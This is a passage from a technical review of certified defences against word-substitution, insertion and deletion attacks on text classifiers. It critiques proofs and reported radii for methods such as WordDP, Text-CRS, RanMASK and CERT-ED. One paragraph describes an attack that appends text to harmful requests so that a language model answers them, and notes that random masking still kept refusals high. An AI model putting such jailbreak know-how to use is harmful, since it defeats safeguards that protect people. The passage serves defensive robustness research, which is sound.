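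The method did much worse on Amazon reviews with five possible labels, where the convolutional network had a certified accuracy of 24.92%. This was still higher than the deterministic bounds of the time. Ye and colleagues give no clean accuracy for this test, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the classifier and how much from the certificate. I suspect that neighbouring ratings split the vote, which shrinks the top label's lead, while 2B is the same as with two labels.

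### WordDP and differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) applies differential privacy, the theory behind the first smoothing certificates for images, to words instead of pixels. A random procedure is ε-differentially private if no outcome is more than e^ε times as likely for one input as for a neighbouring one. Here, two texts are neighbours if the attacker can turn one into the other by replacing at most L words with synonyms.

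If a smoothed classifier has this property, an attack can divide the winning label's average score by at most e^ε and multiply the runner-up's by at most e^ε. The label is therefore safe if

average score of the winner > e^(2ε) · average score of the runner-up.

With two labels, the winning label needs an average score above 0.73 for ε = 0.5, 0.88 for ε = 1 and 0.95 for ε = 1.5. This fits the experiments on IMDB, where the method, called WordDP, certified almost nothing once ε was around 1.5.

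The random procedure is the *exponential mechanism*, a standard differential privacy tool for choosing one item from a finite set. Here the set contains all texts within L replacements of the input. A text's utility is higher when the base classifier's scores for it are closer to those for the input, and the probability of picking a text grows exponentially with its utility.

Computing these probabilities exactly would mean running the base classifier on every text in the set, and there are far too many. Wang and colleagues instead draw texts uniformly and weight each one's scores by the exponential term, so n random copies require only n + 1 runs. With the constants in the paper, the largest possible weight is only e^(ε/2) times the smallest, or 1.65 times for ε = 1, so WordDP is close to an ordinary average over random synonym replacements, slightly biased towards the answer that the base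 classifier gives for the input.

### Why the WordDP certificate is not sound

The required lead in WordDP does not depend on L, so a certificate against 40 replacements needs no larger lead than one against a single replacement. This is suspicious, and the proof has a gap. It assumes that the mechanism chooses from the same set of texts before and after the attack, but that set consists of the texts within L replacements of the input, so it changes when the attacker changes the input.

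A 20-word text in which each word has one synonym is enough for a counterexample when L = 1. The mechanism can choose from 21 texts: the original and the 20 versions with one word replaced. If the base classifier labels all 21 as positive, the average score for "positive" is 1, and WordDP certifies the label for every ε.

Now the attacker replaces the first word. The mechanism again samples from 21 texts, but only two of them, the original and the attacked text, were in the first set. The certificate doesn't restrict the labels of the other 19. If the base classifier labels them all as negative, "negative" wins with more than 80% of the weighted vote at ε = 1, so one replacement has changed a certified label.

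The argument works if both texts lead to the same set. This requires that L is at least the length of the text and that all members of a synonym set have the same synonyms. The first condition fails for most film reviews, since the limits in the experiments include 20 and 40 words, but it holds for a 35-word news item with L = 40. Wang and colleagues assume the second condition, although lists built with a similarity threshold generally violate it.

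The sampling step also has a smaller error. Its confidence interval applies to values between 0 and 1, but a weighted score can reach 2.2 at ε = 1. Dividing all weights by the largest possible weight would fix this.

### What the WordDP experiments can still show

Wang and colleagues tested a small recurrent network on IMDB and on AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories. Among texts with a WordDP certificate, the network classified up to 97.2% of the attacked versions correctly on IMDB and up to 71.9% on AG News. They report 72.7% and 64.7% for SAFER. For two other defences, they took accuracy under attack from earlier papers. Those figures count all texts, not only certified ones, so this comparison favours WordDP, but both defences still scored higher on AG News, with 82.3% and 90.9%.

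The smoothed network classified close to 100% of the clean examples correctly. If the certificates had held against this attack, accuracy on the attacked versions would also have been close to 100%, rather than 71.9%. However, the attack took its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built thesaurus. If the defence used other synonym lists, some attacked texts were outside the certified set. The result therefore doesn't prove that the certificates failed for the substitutions they covered, but it does show that a certificate may guarantee little against an attacker who uses a different thesaurus.

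Wang and colleagues also complain that SAFER is slow because it has to compute the overlaps between word lists. They measured 230.35 seconds per text on IMDB and 96.68 on AG News, compared with 6.25 and 3.21 seconds for WordDP, which is 30 to 37 times faster. The slowness seems to come more from the implementation than from the method. A word's overlap is the same in every text, so a program can look it up in a stored table and multiply. The program would still have to run the base classifier on each copy, as any smoothing method does.

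### Making close synonyms more likely

Zhang and colleagues call SAFER's uniform distribution over replacements unrealistic, because "excellent" is closer to "good" than "admirable" is. This objection does not undermine the certificate, since the defender chooses the distribution and the guarantee holds whichever listed synonym the attacker picks. But drawing close synonyms more often may well give the base classifier better copies of the text to classify.

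In their scheme, each word has a list of synonyms ranked by similarity, with the word itself at position 0. Each step down the list multiplies the probability of a replacement by e^(−ε), where ε is a noise setting unrelated to the ε in WordDP. For a list of s synonyms they set ε = 5/s, so with s = 100 each word is about 5% less likely to be chosen than the one above it.

The size of an attack is the sum of the ranks of all the synonyms it uses. With vote shares p_A for the winner and p_B for the runner-up, the certified radius is the larger of

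ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε.

For s = 100 and a vote of 90% to 10%, these are 22 and 32. A radius of 32 would cover 32 words replaced with their nearest synonyms, or eight words replaced with their fourth-nearest. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a 50-word sentence with a radius of 200, where the attacker may replace every word with any of its four nearest synonyms.

The table gives certified accuracies with BERT for lists of 50 and 250 synonyms. CISS, the third method, adds Gaussian noise to an encoded version of the text. Its radius applies to the encoding, not to words.

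| Dataset | SAFER, 50 / 250 | CISS, 50 / 250 | Text-CRS, 50 / 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0 / 87.2 | 85.6 / 85.6 | 92.8 / 91.2 |
| Amazon | 90.2 / 86.2 | 84.4 / 83.2 | 93.6 / 87.6 |
| IMDB | 86.4 / 75.8 | 84.8 / 84.0 | 89.6 / 78.8 |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method, Text-CRS, is more accurate than SAFER and CISS in all settings. Their results contain two exceptions, CISS on IMDB with 250 synonyms and SAFER on Amazon with a recurrent network and 50 synonyms, though the second difference is only one text out of 500. More seriously, they state no radius for these figures. SAFER's certificate covers an attacker who changes every word at once, whereas a Text-CRS certificate with a small radius might cover only a few close synonyms, so the table can't show which method protects better.

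They also ran the three methods on texts that TextFooler, a well-known substitution attack, had successfully altered to fool an unprotected model. Averaged over datasets and models, Text-CRS labelled 88.0% of these texts correctly and certified them, compared with 86.5% for SAFER. CISS, which they could test only with BERT, reached 57.5%.

The proof has a gap similar to the one in WordDP. When an attacker replaces "good" with "excellent", the smoothed classifier receives only "excellent" and draws from the list for that word. The proof instead treats the attack as a shift along one fixed list, as if the classifier still drew from the list for "good" but started one place further down. Suppose "fine" is second on the list for "good" and fortieth on the list for "excellent". With s = 100, the attack makes "fine" about 6.7 times less likely to appear in a copy, while the proof allows for a factor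 of at most 1.05. The radius would be valid if the words of each group lay on a single line and every list followed that order, but real word lists are not ordered this way.

### Noise on the word vectors

In *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) draw copies by adding Gaussian noise to each word's vector instead of choosing from synonym lists. Their method, Text-RS, uses this noise because synonyms usually lie a short and fairly uniform distance apart. The standard deviation σ of a word's noise depends on the distance to the farthest of its nearest synonyms (five in the experiments), multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that the network learns during training.

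The guarantee adapts the Gaussian formula for images. If the attacker replaces one word, the label is safe as long as the word's vector moves by less than the radius R that the formula gives for that word's σ. For several words, the required σ grows with the square root of their number. Suppose there are two labels and σ equals the distance to the farthest synonym. The guarantee then requires a vote share of 0.84 for one replacement, 0.977 for four and 0.9987 for nine, so in practice it cannot cover an attacker who can change every word of a film review.

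Here too, the noise depends on the input text. The theorem assumes the same σ before and after the attack, but the replacement word has its own σ. In the 300 dimensions that Zhang, Yao and colleagues use for their smaller networks, a 10% larger σ typically makes the squared length of the noise 21% larger, while the random variation in that squared length is only about 8%. A worst-case base classifier could usually identify which of the two words was in the text from the amount of noise alone. Giving all words in a synonym group the same σ would make the theorem's assumption hold.

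Despite its title, the paper reports only accuracies under attack and no certified accuracy. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Text-RS kept 80.6% to 85.1% accuracy under five substitution attacks. With BERT, it kept 37.8% to 40.5% under three attacks that use a language model to propose changes. This is far better than the 7.3% to 13.1% of an unprotected BERT, but less than half of BERT's clean accuracy.

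*CluCERT* applies synonym replacement to large language models. It first reduces the text to its most informative words, then makes several copies, masking some words at random in each and filling the gaps with synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and counts only the votes from the largest group. The certificate uses the bound for masking, multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliably the refilled text keeps its meaning.

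The bound borrowed from masking depends on a masked word having no effect on the resulting copy. CluCERT replaces the masked word with one of its synonyms, so "thoughtful" and "polite" can lead to different copies even when they are masked. The bound is therefore too optimistic even with γ = 1, and more so with a smaller γ. As with SAFER's free words, the problem would disappear if all synonyms of a word had the same list of refills.

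SAFER is the only one of these methods I would rely on for a certificate, because its bound compares the randomized copies actually generated from the original and attacked texts.

### Does the defender know the attacker's table?

The main objection, raised by Zeng and colleagues, is that the defender must know which synonyms the attacker will use. This applies to SAFER as much as to the others. If the attacker uses one word outside the table, the certificate no longer applies, however large the lead was. *S-GBT* (2026) still makes this assumption, defining the attack as replacing words with their nearest neighbours in a fixed vector space.

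The defender's synonym table only has to contain the attacker's, not match it exactly. A defender who is unsure what the attacker will use can lower the similarity threshold or merge several thesauruses, then measure how much certified accuracy drops. The drop may be large, because adding synonyms reduces the worst-case overlap and makes the larger groups less likely to fit within K.

Misspellings are a bigger weakness of the method than unusual synonyms, because no thesaurus lists them. Zhang and colleagues say a spell checker can easily correct them. If the defender always runs the same checker before smoothing, the certificate covers every misspelled text that the checker turns back into the original or into a text the table allows. It doesn't cover typos that form other words, such as "expend" for "spend".

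Smoothing with synonyms also helps against some attacks that the synonym table doesn't cover, though without a guarantee. Zhang and colleagues tested SAFER on texts that other attacks had altered so that an unprotected model misclassified them. On average, SAFER correctly classified 80.0% of the reordered texts, 71.8% of those with inserted synonyms and 66.8% of those with deleted words. These figures are probably too favourable, because the attacks targeted the unprotected model, not SAFER.

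The best argument for a synonym table is that it lets a certificate cover many more replaced words. A certificate against arbitrary replacements can't cover every word of a text, since the attacker could then write a different text. SAFER can cover every word because its replacements are supposed to preserve the meaning. This is useful against someone who rewrites a product review so that it still reads naturally, since they will mostly stay close to a good thesaurus. It is less useful against a spammer who doesn't mind odd spelling and has no reason to stick to synonyms. A certified accuracy such as 87.35% means little without the synonym table used, and figures from different tables are not comparable.

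Ye and colleagues suggest extending the method to words outside the list by adding the placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set. This would hardly work with uniform draws, because the placeholder would need its own perturbation set, and 100 words can't overlap much with the perturbation sets of a whole vocabulary. For the extension to work, the placeholder would have to appear in the copies far more often than once in a hundred draws, whichever word it replaces, but a smoothing distribution that does this no longer needs a synonym table.

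## Masking words at random to cover any word replacement

A defender who randomly masks most of the words in each copy of a text doesn't need a synonym table. The certificate covers a limited number of replaced words, and the replacements can be synonyms, misspellings or unrelated words.

### From hidden pixels to hidden words

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed the method for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Randomized ablation, as they call it, keeps k randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, the best setting kept only 45. The smoothed classifier labelled 96.72% of the test images correctly. Its *median certified radius*, the largest radius at which at least half of the test images are both correctly labelled and certified, was 8 pixels.

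Accuracy rose with the number of visible pixels, from 32.32% with 5 to 98.75% with 100, but the median radius fell to 4 with 100 pixels visible.

Lee and colleagues had replaced pixels with random values instead of hiding them. Levine and Feizi calculate that this method gives median radii of 4 pixels on the digits and 1 colour value on ImageNet. Their own masking method gives 8 and 16 whole pixels. At equal vote shares, random replacement never gives a smaller radius than masking, so masking's advantage must come from higher vote shares. A base classifier can ignore pixels it can see are missing, whereas random values look like real ones. When about a tenth of the values are kept in an example the size of an ImageNet photo, the copy with hidden pixels carries more than twice as much information about the original as the copy with random values.

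The network must therefore distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Levine and Feizi encode each grey value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0), which matches no real colour. Language models such as BERT and RoBERTa already have a mask token because they were originally trained to guess masked words. Zeng and colleagues use this token in RanMASK, their version of the method for text, and also train the base classifier on masked text.

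### The chance that an edited word stays visible

Suppose a text has h words and each copy shows k of them, with every choice of k positions equally likely. There are C(h, k) such choices, where C(h, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from h. If the attacker has replaced d words, C(h − d, k) of the choices avoid all of them. The probability that a copy shows at least one edited word is therefore

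Δ(d) = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

As with independent masking, a label's vote share can fall by at most this probability. Levine and Feizi therefore certify d edits if

p − Δ(d) > 0.5,

where p is the lower limit on the vote share from sampling.

For a text of 40 words with four visible in each copy, the first edited word is hidden in 36 of 40 cases. If it is hidden, 35 of the other 39 positions are hidden too, so the chance for two words is 36/40 × 35/39, and so on:

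| Edited words d | Chance that all are hidden, 1 − Δ(d) | Vote share needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | above 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.808 | above 0.692 |
| 3 | 0.723 | above 0.777 |
| 4 | 0.645 | above 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.573 | above 0.927 |
| 6 | 0.507 | above 0.993 |

A vote share of 0.80 certifies three word replacements. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify seven, because the chance that all seven are masked is only 0.448.

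The masking rate ρ, the share of words hidden in each copy, largely determines this ceiling. For long texts, 1 − Δ(d) is close to ρ^d, which must stay above one half, so masking half of the words or fewer certifies nothing. The ceiling is one word at a rate of 70%, three at 80%, six at 90% and 13 at 95%. At most of these rates, a 400-word article has the same ceiling as a 200-word one.

### A sharper theorem and an unsafe shortcut

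Zeng and colleagues prove a sharper bound, in which the vote share falls by at most β·Δ(d). Here β is the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a masked copy of the original text, given that the copy leaves unmasked at least one of the positions the attacker edits. This β is not the replacement or masking probability of the earlier sections.

Copies that leave an edited position unmasked have total probability Δ(d), and the classifier gave the winning label to a share β of them before the edit. The attacker can therefore lower that label's probability by at most βΔ(d). Levine and Feizi's bound is the case β = 1, where all of these copies had received the winning label.

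The theorem is correct, but β depends on which positions the attacker chooses. A certificate has to hold for every choice, so it needs the largest β over all sets of d positions. Zeng and colleagues instead averaged β over 200 random sets of positions, calculating each β from up to 10,000 copies. The average was almost identical to the overall vote share p, so they used p in place of β in all their experiments.

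This agreement holds for any base classifier. Every copy shows exactly k words, so randomly placed edits are equally likely to affect each copy. Whether they affect a copy is therefore independent of its vote, and the average β is exactly p. The tiny differences in the experiment are probably sampling noise. The average doesn't show how high β is at the worst positions, which are the ones an attacker looks for. Many attack programs begin by ranking the words by their effect on the classifier.

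With β = p, the condition becomes p × (1 − Δ(d)) > 0.5. For the 40-word text, this lowers the vote share needed for three edits from 0.777 to 0.692, and for four edits from 0.855 to 0.776, so a vote share of 0.80 appears to certify four edits instead of three. But the condition only establishes that more than half of the votes survive on average if the edits fall on random positions.

The shortcut can certify a label that an attacker can change. For example, a 20-word text has two possible labels, and each copy leaves one word visible. Sixteen words lead the base classifier to vote "positive" and four lead it to vote "negative", so p is 0.80. The chance that a copy shows one of d edited words is d/20.

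| Edits | p × (1 − Δ), the β = p rule | p − Δ, the β = 1 rule | Positive votes left at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 11 of 20 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 10 of 20 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 9 of 20 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 8 of 20 |

The β = p rule wrongly certifies seven edits. If the attacker replaces seven of the 16 positive words with negative ones, only nine positive votes remain and the label changes. Every copy that showed one of those seven words had voted "positive", so the true β for this attack is 1. The β = 1 rule correctly certifies five edits, because at least 11 positive votes remain after five replacements, while six can produce a tie.

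Zeng and colleagues write that β is by definition far less than 1, but another example in their paper contradicts this. In that example, the only emotional word in a text is "love", so the copies showing it are the ones labelled positive, and β is 1 for an attack on that word. Their figures for very short texts also mix the two rules, β = 1 and β = p. Certifying one edit requires a vote share of 0.83 in a three-word text, which follows from β = 1, but 0.62 in a five-word text, which follows from β = p. With β = 1 the second figure would be 0.70.

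A defender who wants a sharper bound could compute a valid one from the sampled copies. For every set of d positions, the defender finds the share of copies that hide the whole set and vote for the label. If the smallest share exceeds one half by more than the sampling error, no attack on d words can change the label. A 40-word text has 91,390 sets of four positions, and checking them requires no further runs of the base classifier. However, all 91,390 estimates must be reliable at once. For 95% confidence that they are, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, requires a margin of 0.038 with 5,000 copies and 0.012 with 50,000. The method is therefore probably worthwhile only with large samples.

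### Which rule later papers use

Few publications seem to comment on the shortcut. Chen and colleagues mention the extra variable when discussing related work, but they do not call its use an error. However, the rule with β = 1 is already tight when only p is known, and replacing β with p adds no information, so it can't validly improve the rule. This also holds for a fixed number of visible words, apart from a tiny rounding effect.

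*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which covers images and graphs, also describes the certificate for masked inputs as a check that p − Δ exceeds one half. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares its method with Levine and Feizi's original certificate and notes that *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* gives a tighter certificate. For the single most likely label, however, the same vote shares can improve on p − Δ only slightly, because that bound is exact up to rounding.

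Some work on text still uses the shortcut. *MaskPure* (2024) explicitly sets β to about p. *RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to raise its ranking. Its bound uses the average relevance score of the masked copies, which appears to leave a similar gap because the copies that show the attacker's words may score well above that average.

Comparing these results therefore requires knowing which rule produced the radii. If a paper gives the vote shares and text lengths, a reader can quickly recalculate the radii with β = 1.

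### The reported radii

Zeng and colleagues tested RanMASK with RoBERTa on 1,000 test texts each from AG News and SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The last column of the table gives the largest radius that a 40-word text could have if the vote were unanimous, whichever rule one uses.

| Masking rate | AG News: clean accuracy (%) | AG News: median radius | SST2: clean accuracy (%) | SST2: median radius | Ceiling for 40 words |
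|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 89.3 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | not given | not given | 11 |

The median radius is five words on AG News, at masking rates of 90% and 95%, and two words on SST2, at 70% and 80%. The SST2 rates lower clean accuracy by about ten percentage points compared with light masking. At a rate of 90% on SST2, the base classifier could no longer learn the task, because most copies hide the few words that express the sentiment. News topics depend on more words, so some of them usually remain visible.

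Several of these medians are higher than the theorem allows. At a masking rate of 40%, a single edited word is hidden in only 40% of copies, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing. Yet the paper reports a median radius of 1. The published algorithm probably explains this. It raises the number of edits until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. If the program used in the experiments did the same, every median in the table is one too high, and the headline results should be four words and one word.

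Huang and colleagues reran RanMASK on AG News and found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, each one lower than the original figure. This fits the explanation above but does not confirm it, because the training and the test sample also differed. *MaskPure* reports a median radius of 1 at a masking rate of 10%, which is impossible for the same reason as the figure for 40%.

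Replacing the β = p shortcut with β = 1 may lower the AG News result slightly further. If a 40-word text has a radius of 4 under the β = p rule at a masking rate of 90%, its vote share is between 0.776 and 0.873. In most of that range, the β = 1 rule certifies three edits, and it certifies four only above 0.855. A valid median for AG News is therefore probably three or four words, not five.

On longer texts, the radius depends strongly on the task. Huang and colleagues tested RanMASK on classifying emails, averaging 228 words, as spam or legitimate. At a masking rate of 90%, the median radius was 6 and clean accuracy was 97.65%. At 95%, the radius rose to 11 and accuracy fell only to 96.05%. On IMDB reviews of similar length, the median radius was 2 at 90%, and at 95% accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Deleting words instead of masking them did somewhat better on four of the study's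 five datasets, as the next section describes.

### Accuracy under attack

Zeng and colleagues also attacked the smoothed classifier with three programs. TextFooler replaces words with others that have similar word vectors, BERT-Attack uses BERT to generate replacements that fit the context, and DeepWordBug misspells words by changing characters. These programs can edit more words than the certificate covers.

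RanMASK combined the copies either by voting or by averaging the *logits*, the raw scores that a network computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. The table shows accuracy under attack on AG News, in per cent, with RoBERTa and a masking rate of 90%:

| Defence | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Training on attacked texts | 23.7 | 39.1 | 49.7 |
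| RanMASK, averaged scores | 42.7 | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| RanMASK, voting | 55.1 | 41.1 | 57.5 |

Clean accuracy was about 94% without a defence and 89% to 91% with RanMASK. RanMASK with voting beat every other defence in the comparison under all three attacks. With averaged scores, it did worse under BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug than training on attacked texts did.

Against TextFooler, RanMASK was much more accurate on longer texts, with an accuracy of 66.3% on news items of more than 50 words and 30.4% on items of 11 to 20 words. At this masking rate, each copy of a short item has only one or two visible words. Clean accuracy on short items was also lower, at 80.0% compared with 93.1% for the unprotected model.

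The attack tests on SST2 and IMDB used a masking rate of only 30%, which is too low to certify anything. RanMASK with voting still raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.4% to 12.9% on SST2 and from 0.5% to 18.0% on IMDB. Zeng and colleagues say this is because attacks are fragile. An attack often works only if all its replacements are present, so hiding just one can restore the correct label.

Choosing the masked words with a language model improved the result on SST2 to 23.4%. Words that the model finds unlikely in their context are more likely to come from an attacker, so the program masks them more often. This is a sensible practical defence, but the formula for Δ no longer applies, because the attacker's words now influence which other words the program masks. Identical masked copies of the original and edited texts can therefore have different probabilities. A defender who needs a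 certificate has to choose the masked positions independently of the words.

RanMASK did much better on spam, where Huang and colleagues used a masking rate of 90%. TextFooler reduced the unprotected model's accuracy to 36.2%, but the smoothed classifier was still 93.9% accurate under attack. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if it took more than ten minutes. Smoothing makes each query slower, so this time limit somewhat favours the smoothed classifier.

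### Why voting misleads attacks that follow scores

The comparison between RanMASK and SAFER shows how much accuracy under attack can depend on the way the copies are combined. Zeng and colleagues ran both methods with BERT on AG News:

| Defence | Combination | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.6 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| SAFER | averaged scores | 26.1 | 29.0 | 31.9 |
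| SAFER | voting | 78.6 | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | averaged scores | 47.3 | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | voting | 51.9 | 46.3 | 51.8 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | averaged scores | 13.2 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | voting | 68.6 | 63.0 | 77.1 |

SAFER looks far better than RanMASK at its usual masking rate when both use voting, but RanMASK is ahead against all three attacks when both average their scores, even though SAFER used the same synonym table as TextFooler. If RanMASK masks only 5% of the words, an edited word stays visible in about 95% of the masked copies, so this version can't certify even a single edit. Its accuracy under TextFooler is only 13.2% with averaged scores, but voting raises this to 68.6%, well above the version with 90% masking.

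All three attack programs are *score-based*. They look for the word that affects the classifier's score most, try several replacements, keep the one that lowers the score furthest, and move on to the next word. This works only if replacing a single word changes the score.

Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each of 100 copies, and replacing one word lowers this to 0.85. Every copy still votes for the correct label, so the vote share stays at 100%, and a program that uses only the vote share can't distinguish this useful replacement from a useless one. The average score falls, so a program that uses it keeps the replacement and searches for another. A few more such replacements may change the label in both cases, but only the program that uses the average can tell which ones help.

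The effect is strongest when the copies almost always agree. Zeng and colleagues measured the entropy of the predictions, which is zero when all copies agree. At the start of the TextFooler attacks, it averaged 0.006 for SAFER and 0.025 for RanMASK with 5% masking, but 0.587 with 90% masking. Heavily masked copies often disagree, so even small edits change the vote share, which gives the attacker some guidance. This explains why the two ways of combining copies differ by only 5 to 12 percentage points at 90% masking.

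It also explains a strange result from varying the masking rate. With voting, accuracy under attack fell sharply as the rate rose from 5% to 30%, then climbed again up to 90%. With averaged scores, accuracy generally increased with the masking rate, as expected if hiding more words gives more protection. Someone who tuned the masking rate by attacking the voting version could easily settle on 5% and end up with a classifier that has no certificate and little real protection.

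Randomized defences cause similar problems for other attacks. Chen and colleagues built a strong attack that appends text to harmful requests so that a language model will answer them. Against most defences without randomness, the attack reduced the share of requests refused to nearly zero, but models with random masking still refused 80% to 88%. They do not take this as evidence of real robustness, because random changes in the output make it hard for the attack to identify which tokens help.

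Zeng and colleagues recommend that deployed classifiers use voting and that tests of a defence use averaged scores. Voting may help a deployed classifier only briefly, since an attacker can change several words at once or use a program that needs only the final label. Averaging logits loses the certificate, because logits have no fixed limits and a few copies with extreme values can outweigh all the others. Averaging probabilities keeps the certificate, because each copy contributes a number between 0 and 1, so the average can still fall by at most Δ(d). A stricter test of the certified classifier would let the attack program use the averaged scores to guide its search but count an attack as successful only if it changes the vote.

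## Deleting or reordering words at random to cover insertions, deletions and moves

The masking certificate assumes that the attacker leaves the number of words unchanged. A masked copy has one slot per word, so "I like the movie" produces only copies with four slots. If an attacker changes it to "honestly I like the movie", every copy has five. The two texts have no copies in common, so a worst-case base classifier could give all the five-slot copies a different label from the original, however clear the original vote was. Padding the shorter text with an empty slot at the end does not help, because the new word moves all the others one place to the right and all five positions differ.

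Random deletion avoids the problem because it removes words and closes the gaps. The copy "like movie" can come from either text.

### The chance that all edited words vanish

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes each element of a sequence independently with probability p_del, the deletion rate. It applies this method to malware detection, a task with two labels. *CERT-ED* (Huang and colleagues) applies the method to words and extends the proof to any number of labels.

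Replacements are the easiest case. If the attacker has replaced r words, we can imagine deleting words from the original and altered texts with the same coin tosses, so that a word is deleted from one text whenever the word in the same position is deleted from the other.

With probability p_del^r, all r edited words are deleted and the two copies are identical. So, as with masking, the winner's vote share p_A falls by at most 1 − p_del^r, and the runner-up's share p_B rises by at most the same amount.

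The label is safe if the lead p_A − p_B is larger than 2(1 − p_del^r). Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊ log((2 + p_B − p_A)/2) / log(p_del) ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With a deletion rate of 0.9 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the fraction (2 + p_B − p_A)/2 is 0.55. Since 0.9^5 is 0.590 and 0.9^6 is 0.531, five edits keep the power above 0.55 and six do not. The certified radius is 5.

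### Why deletion also covers insertions and moves

If the attacker inserts a word, random deletion removes it with probability p_del, and the remaining text then has the same distribution as a copy of the original with words randomly deleted. If the attacker inserts *a* words, the winning class therefore keeps at least p_del^a · p_A of the votes, where p_A is its share on the original text.

If the attacker deletes d words, the same argument applies in reverse. A copy of the original loses those d words by chance with probability p_del^d, and when it does, it has the same distribution as a copy of the attacked text. Other labels get 1 − p_A of the votes on the original, so they get at most (1 − p_A)/p_del^d of the votes on the attacked text.

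For mixed attacks, the proof uses the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, if the original is "honestly I like the movie" and the attacked version is "I like this movie honestly", their longest common subsequence is "I like movie". It leaves out "honestly" and "the" from the original, and "this" and "honestly" from the attacked version.

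Whenever the deletion removes all the words outside the common subsequence, the copy consists only of shared words. Each way of doing this in one text matches a way of doing it in the other that leaves the same copy. The probabilities of the two differ only by a power of p_del, because the longer text must lose more words. For an attack with a insertions, d deletions and s replacements, the winner's new vote share is at least

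p_del^(a − d) · (p_A − 1 + p_del^(d + s)).

In the example, the texts are equally long and the original has two unshared words. At p_del = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the bound is 0.95 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.76.

The sorted list from the Neyman-Pearson lemma is impractical here because the same copy can arise in several ways. For example, deleting either "very" from "a very very good film" leaves the same words. Huang and colleagues therefore accept a bound that may be lower than necessary.

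With p_del = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the bounds for three edited words are:

| Attack | Lowest vote share |
|---|---|
| Replace three words | 0.679 |
| Insert three words | 0.693 |
| Delete three words | 0.931 |
| Move three words | 0.679 |

Replacements are the worst case for a given number of edits, so the radius for replacements is valid for any mixture. In the earlier example, an attacker could make six insertions alone or 21 deletions alone without changing the label. Both papers count the edits that turn the neighbouring text into the certified one, so their radius for "deletions" applies to an attacker who inserts words into the certified text.

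Moving a word counts as two edits in edit distance but as at most one replacement in the bound, because the two texts become identical once the moved word is deleted from both. A certificate with a radius of 5 therefore also covers five moved words, although the edit distance may be 10.

### Malware detection

In the *RS-Del* experiments, the sequence is a Windows program and its elements are bytes. The base classifier is MalConv, a convolutional network for detecting malware. The results for Sleipnir2, a collection of programs from public sources, were:

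| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Median radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 98.9 | – |
| 90% | 97.1 | 6 |
| 99% | 98.1 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5 | 137 |
| 99.9% | 83.7 | 688 |

Programs tolerate far heavier deletion than sentences because they are much longer. A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of the median file, but small edits matter in malware detection. Huang and colleagues ran a set of rules for the common malware scanner YARA and found that fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83% of matches. At a radius of 128 bytes, their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 91%. Results were worse on a second collection, VTFeed, where a deletion rate of 99% reduced clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

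Attackers have little reason to make a harmless program look malicious. The smoothed classifier can therefore label a program malicious on fewer than half the votes, which enlarges the radius for malware and shrinks it for harmless files. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, this raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without changing the accuracy. The formula allows such a radius only if about 5% of the votes are enough to flag a program.

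### CERT-ED compared with masking

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK on five text datasets, using RoBERTa as the base classifier for both. LUN and SatNews contain news articles, and the task is to detect unreliable or satirical ones. The table gives RanMASK's result first and CERT-ED's second. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the number of texts that the median certificate covers, and for CERT-ED it is a lower bound.

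| Dataset (average words) | Rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Median radius | Texts covered (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (38) | 80% | 93.9 / 93.3 | 2 / 2 | 12.3 / 12.7 |
| IMDB (231) | 90% | 86.9 / 88.3 | 2 / 2 | 14.0 / 14.5 |
| Spam (228) | 90% | 97.7 / 97.8 | 6 / 6 | 37.5 / 38.7 |
| LUN (270) | 90% | 97.9 / 98.3 | 6 / 6 | 34.5 / 37.9 |
| SatNews (385) | 95% | 90.1 / 92.1 | 7 / 8 | 47.1 / 54.8 |

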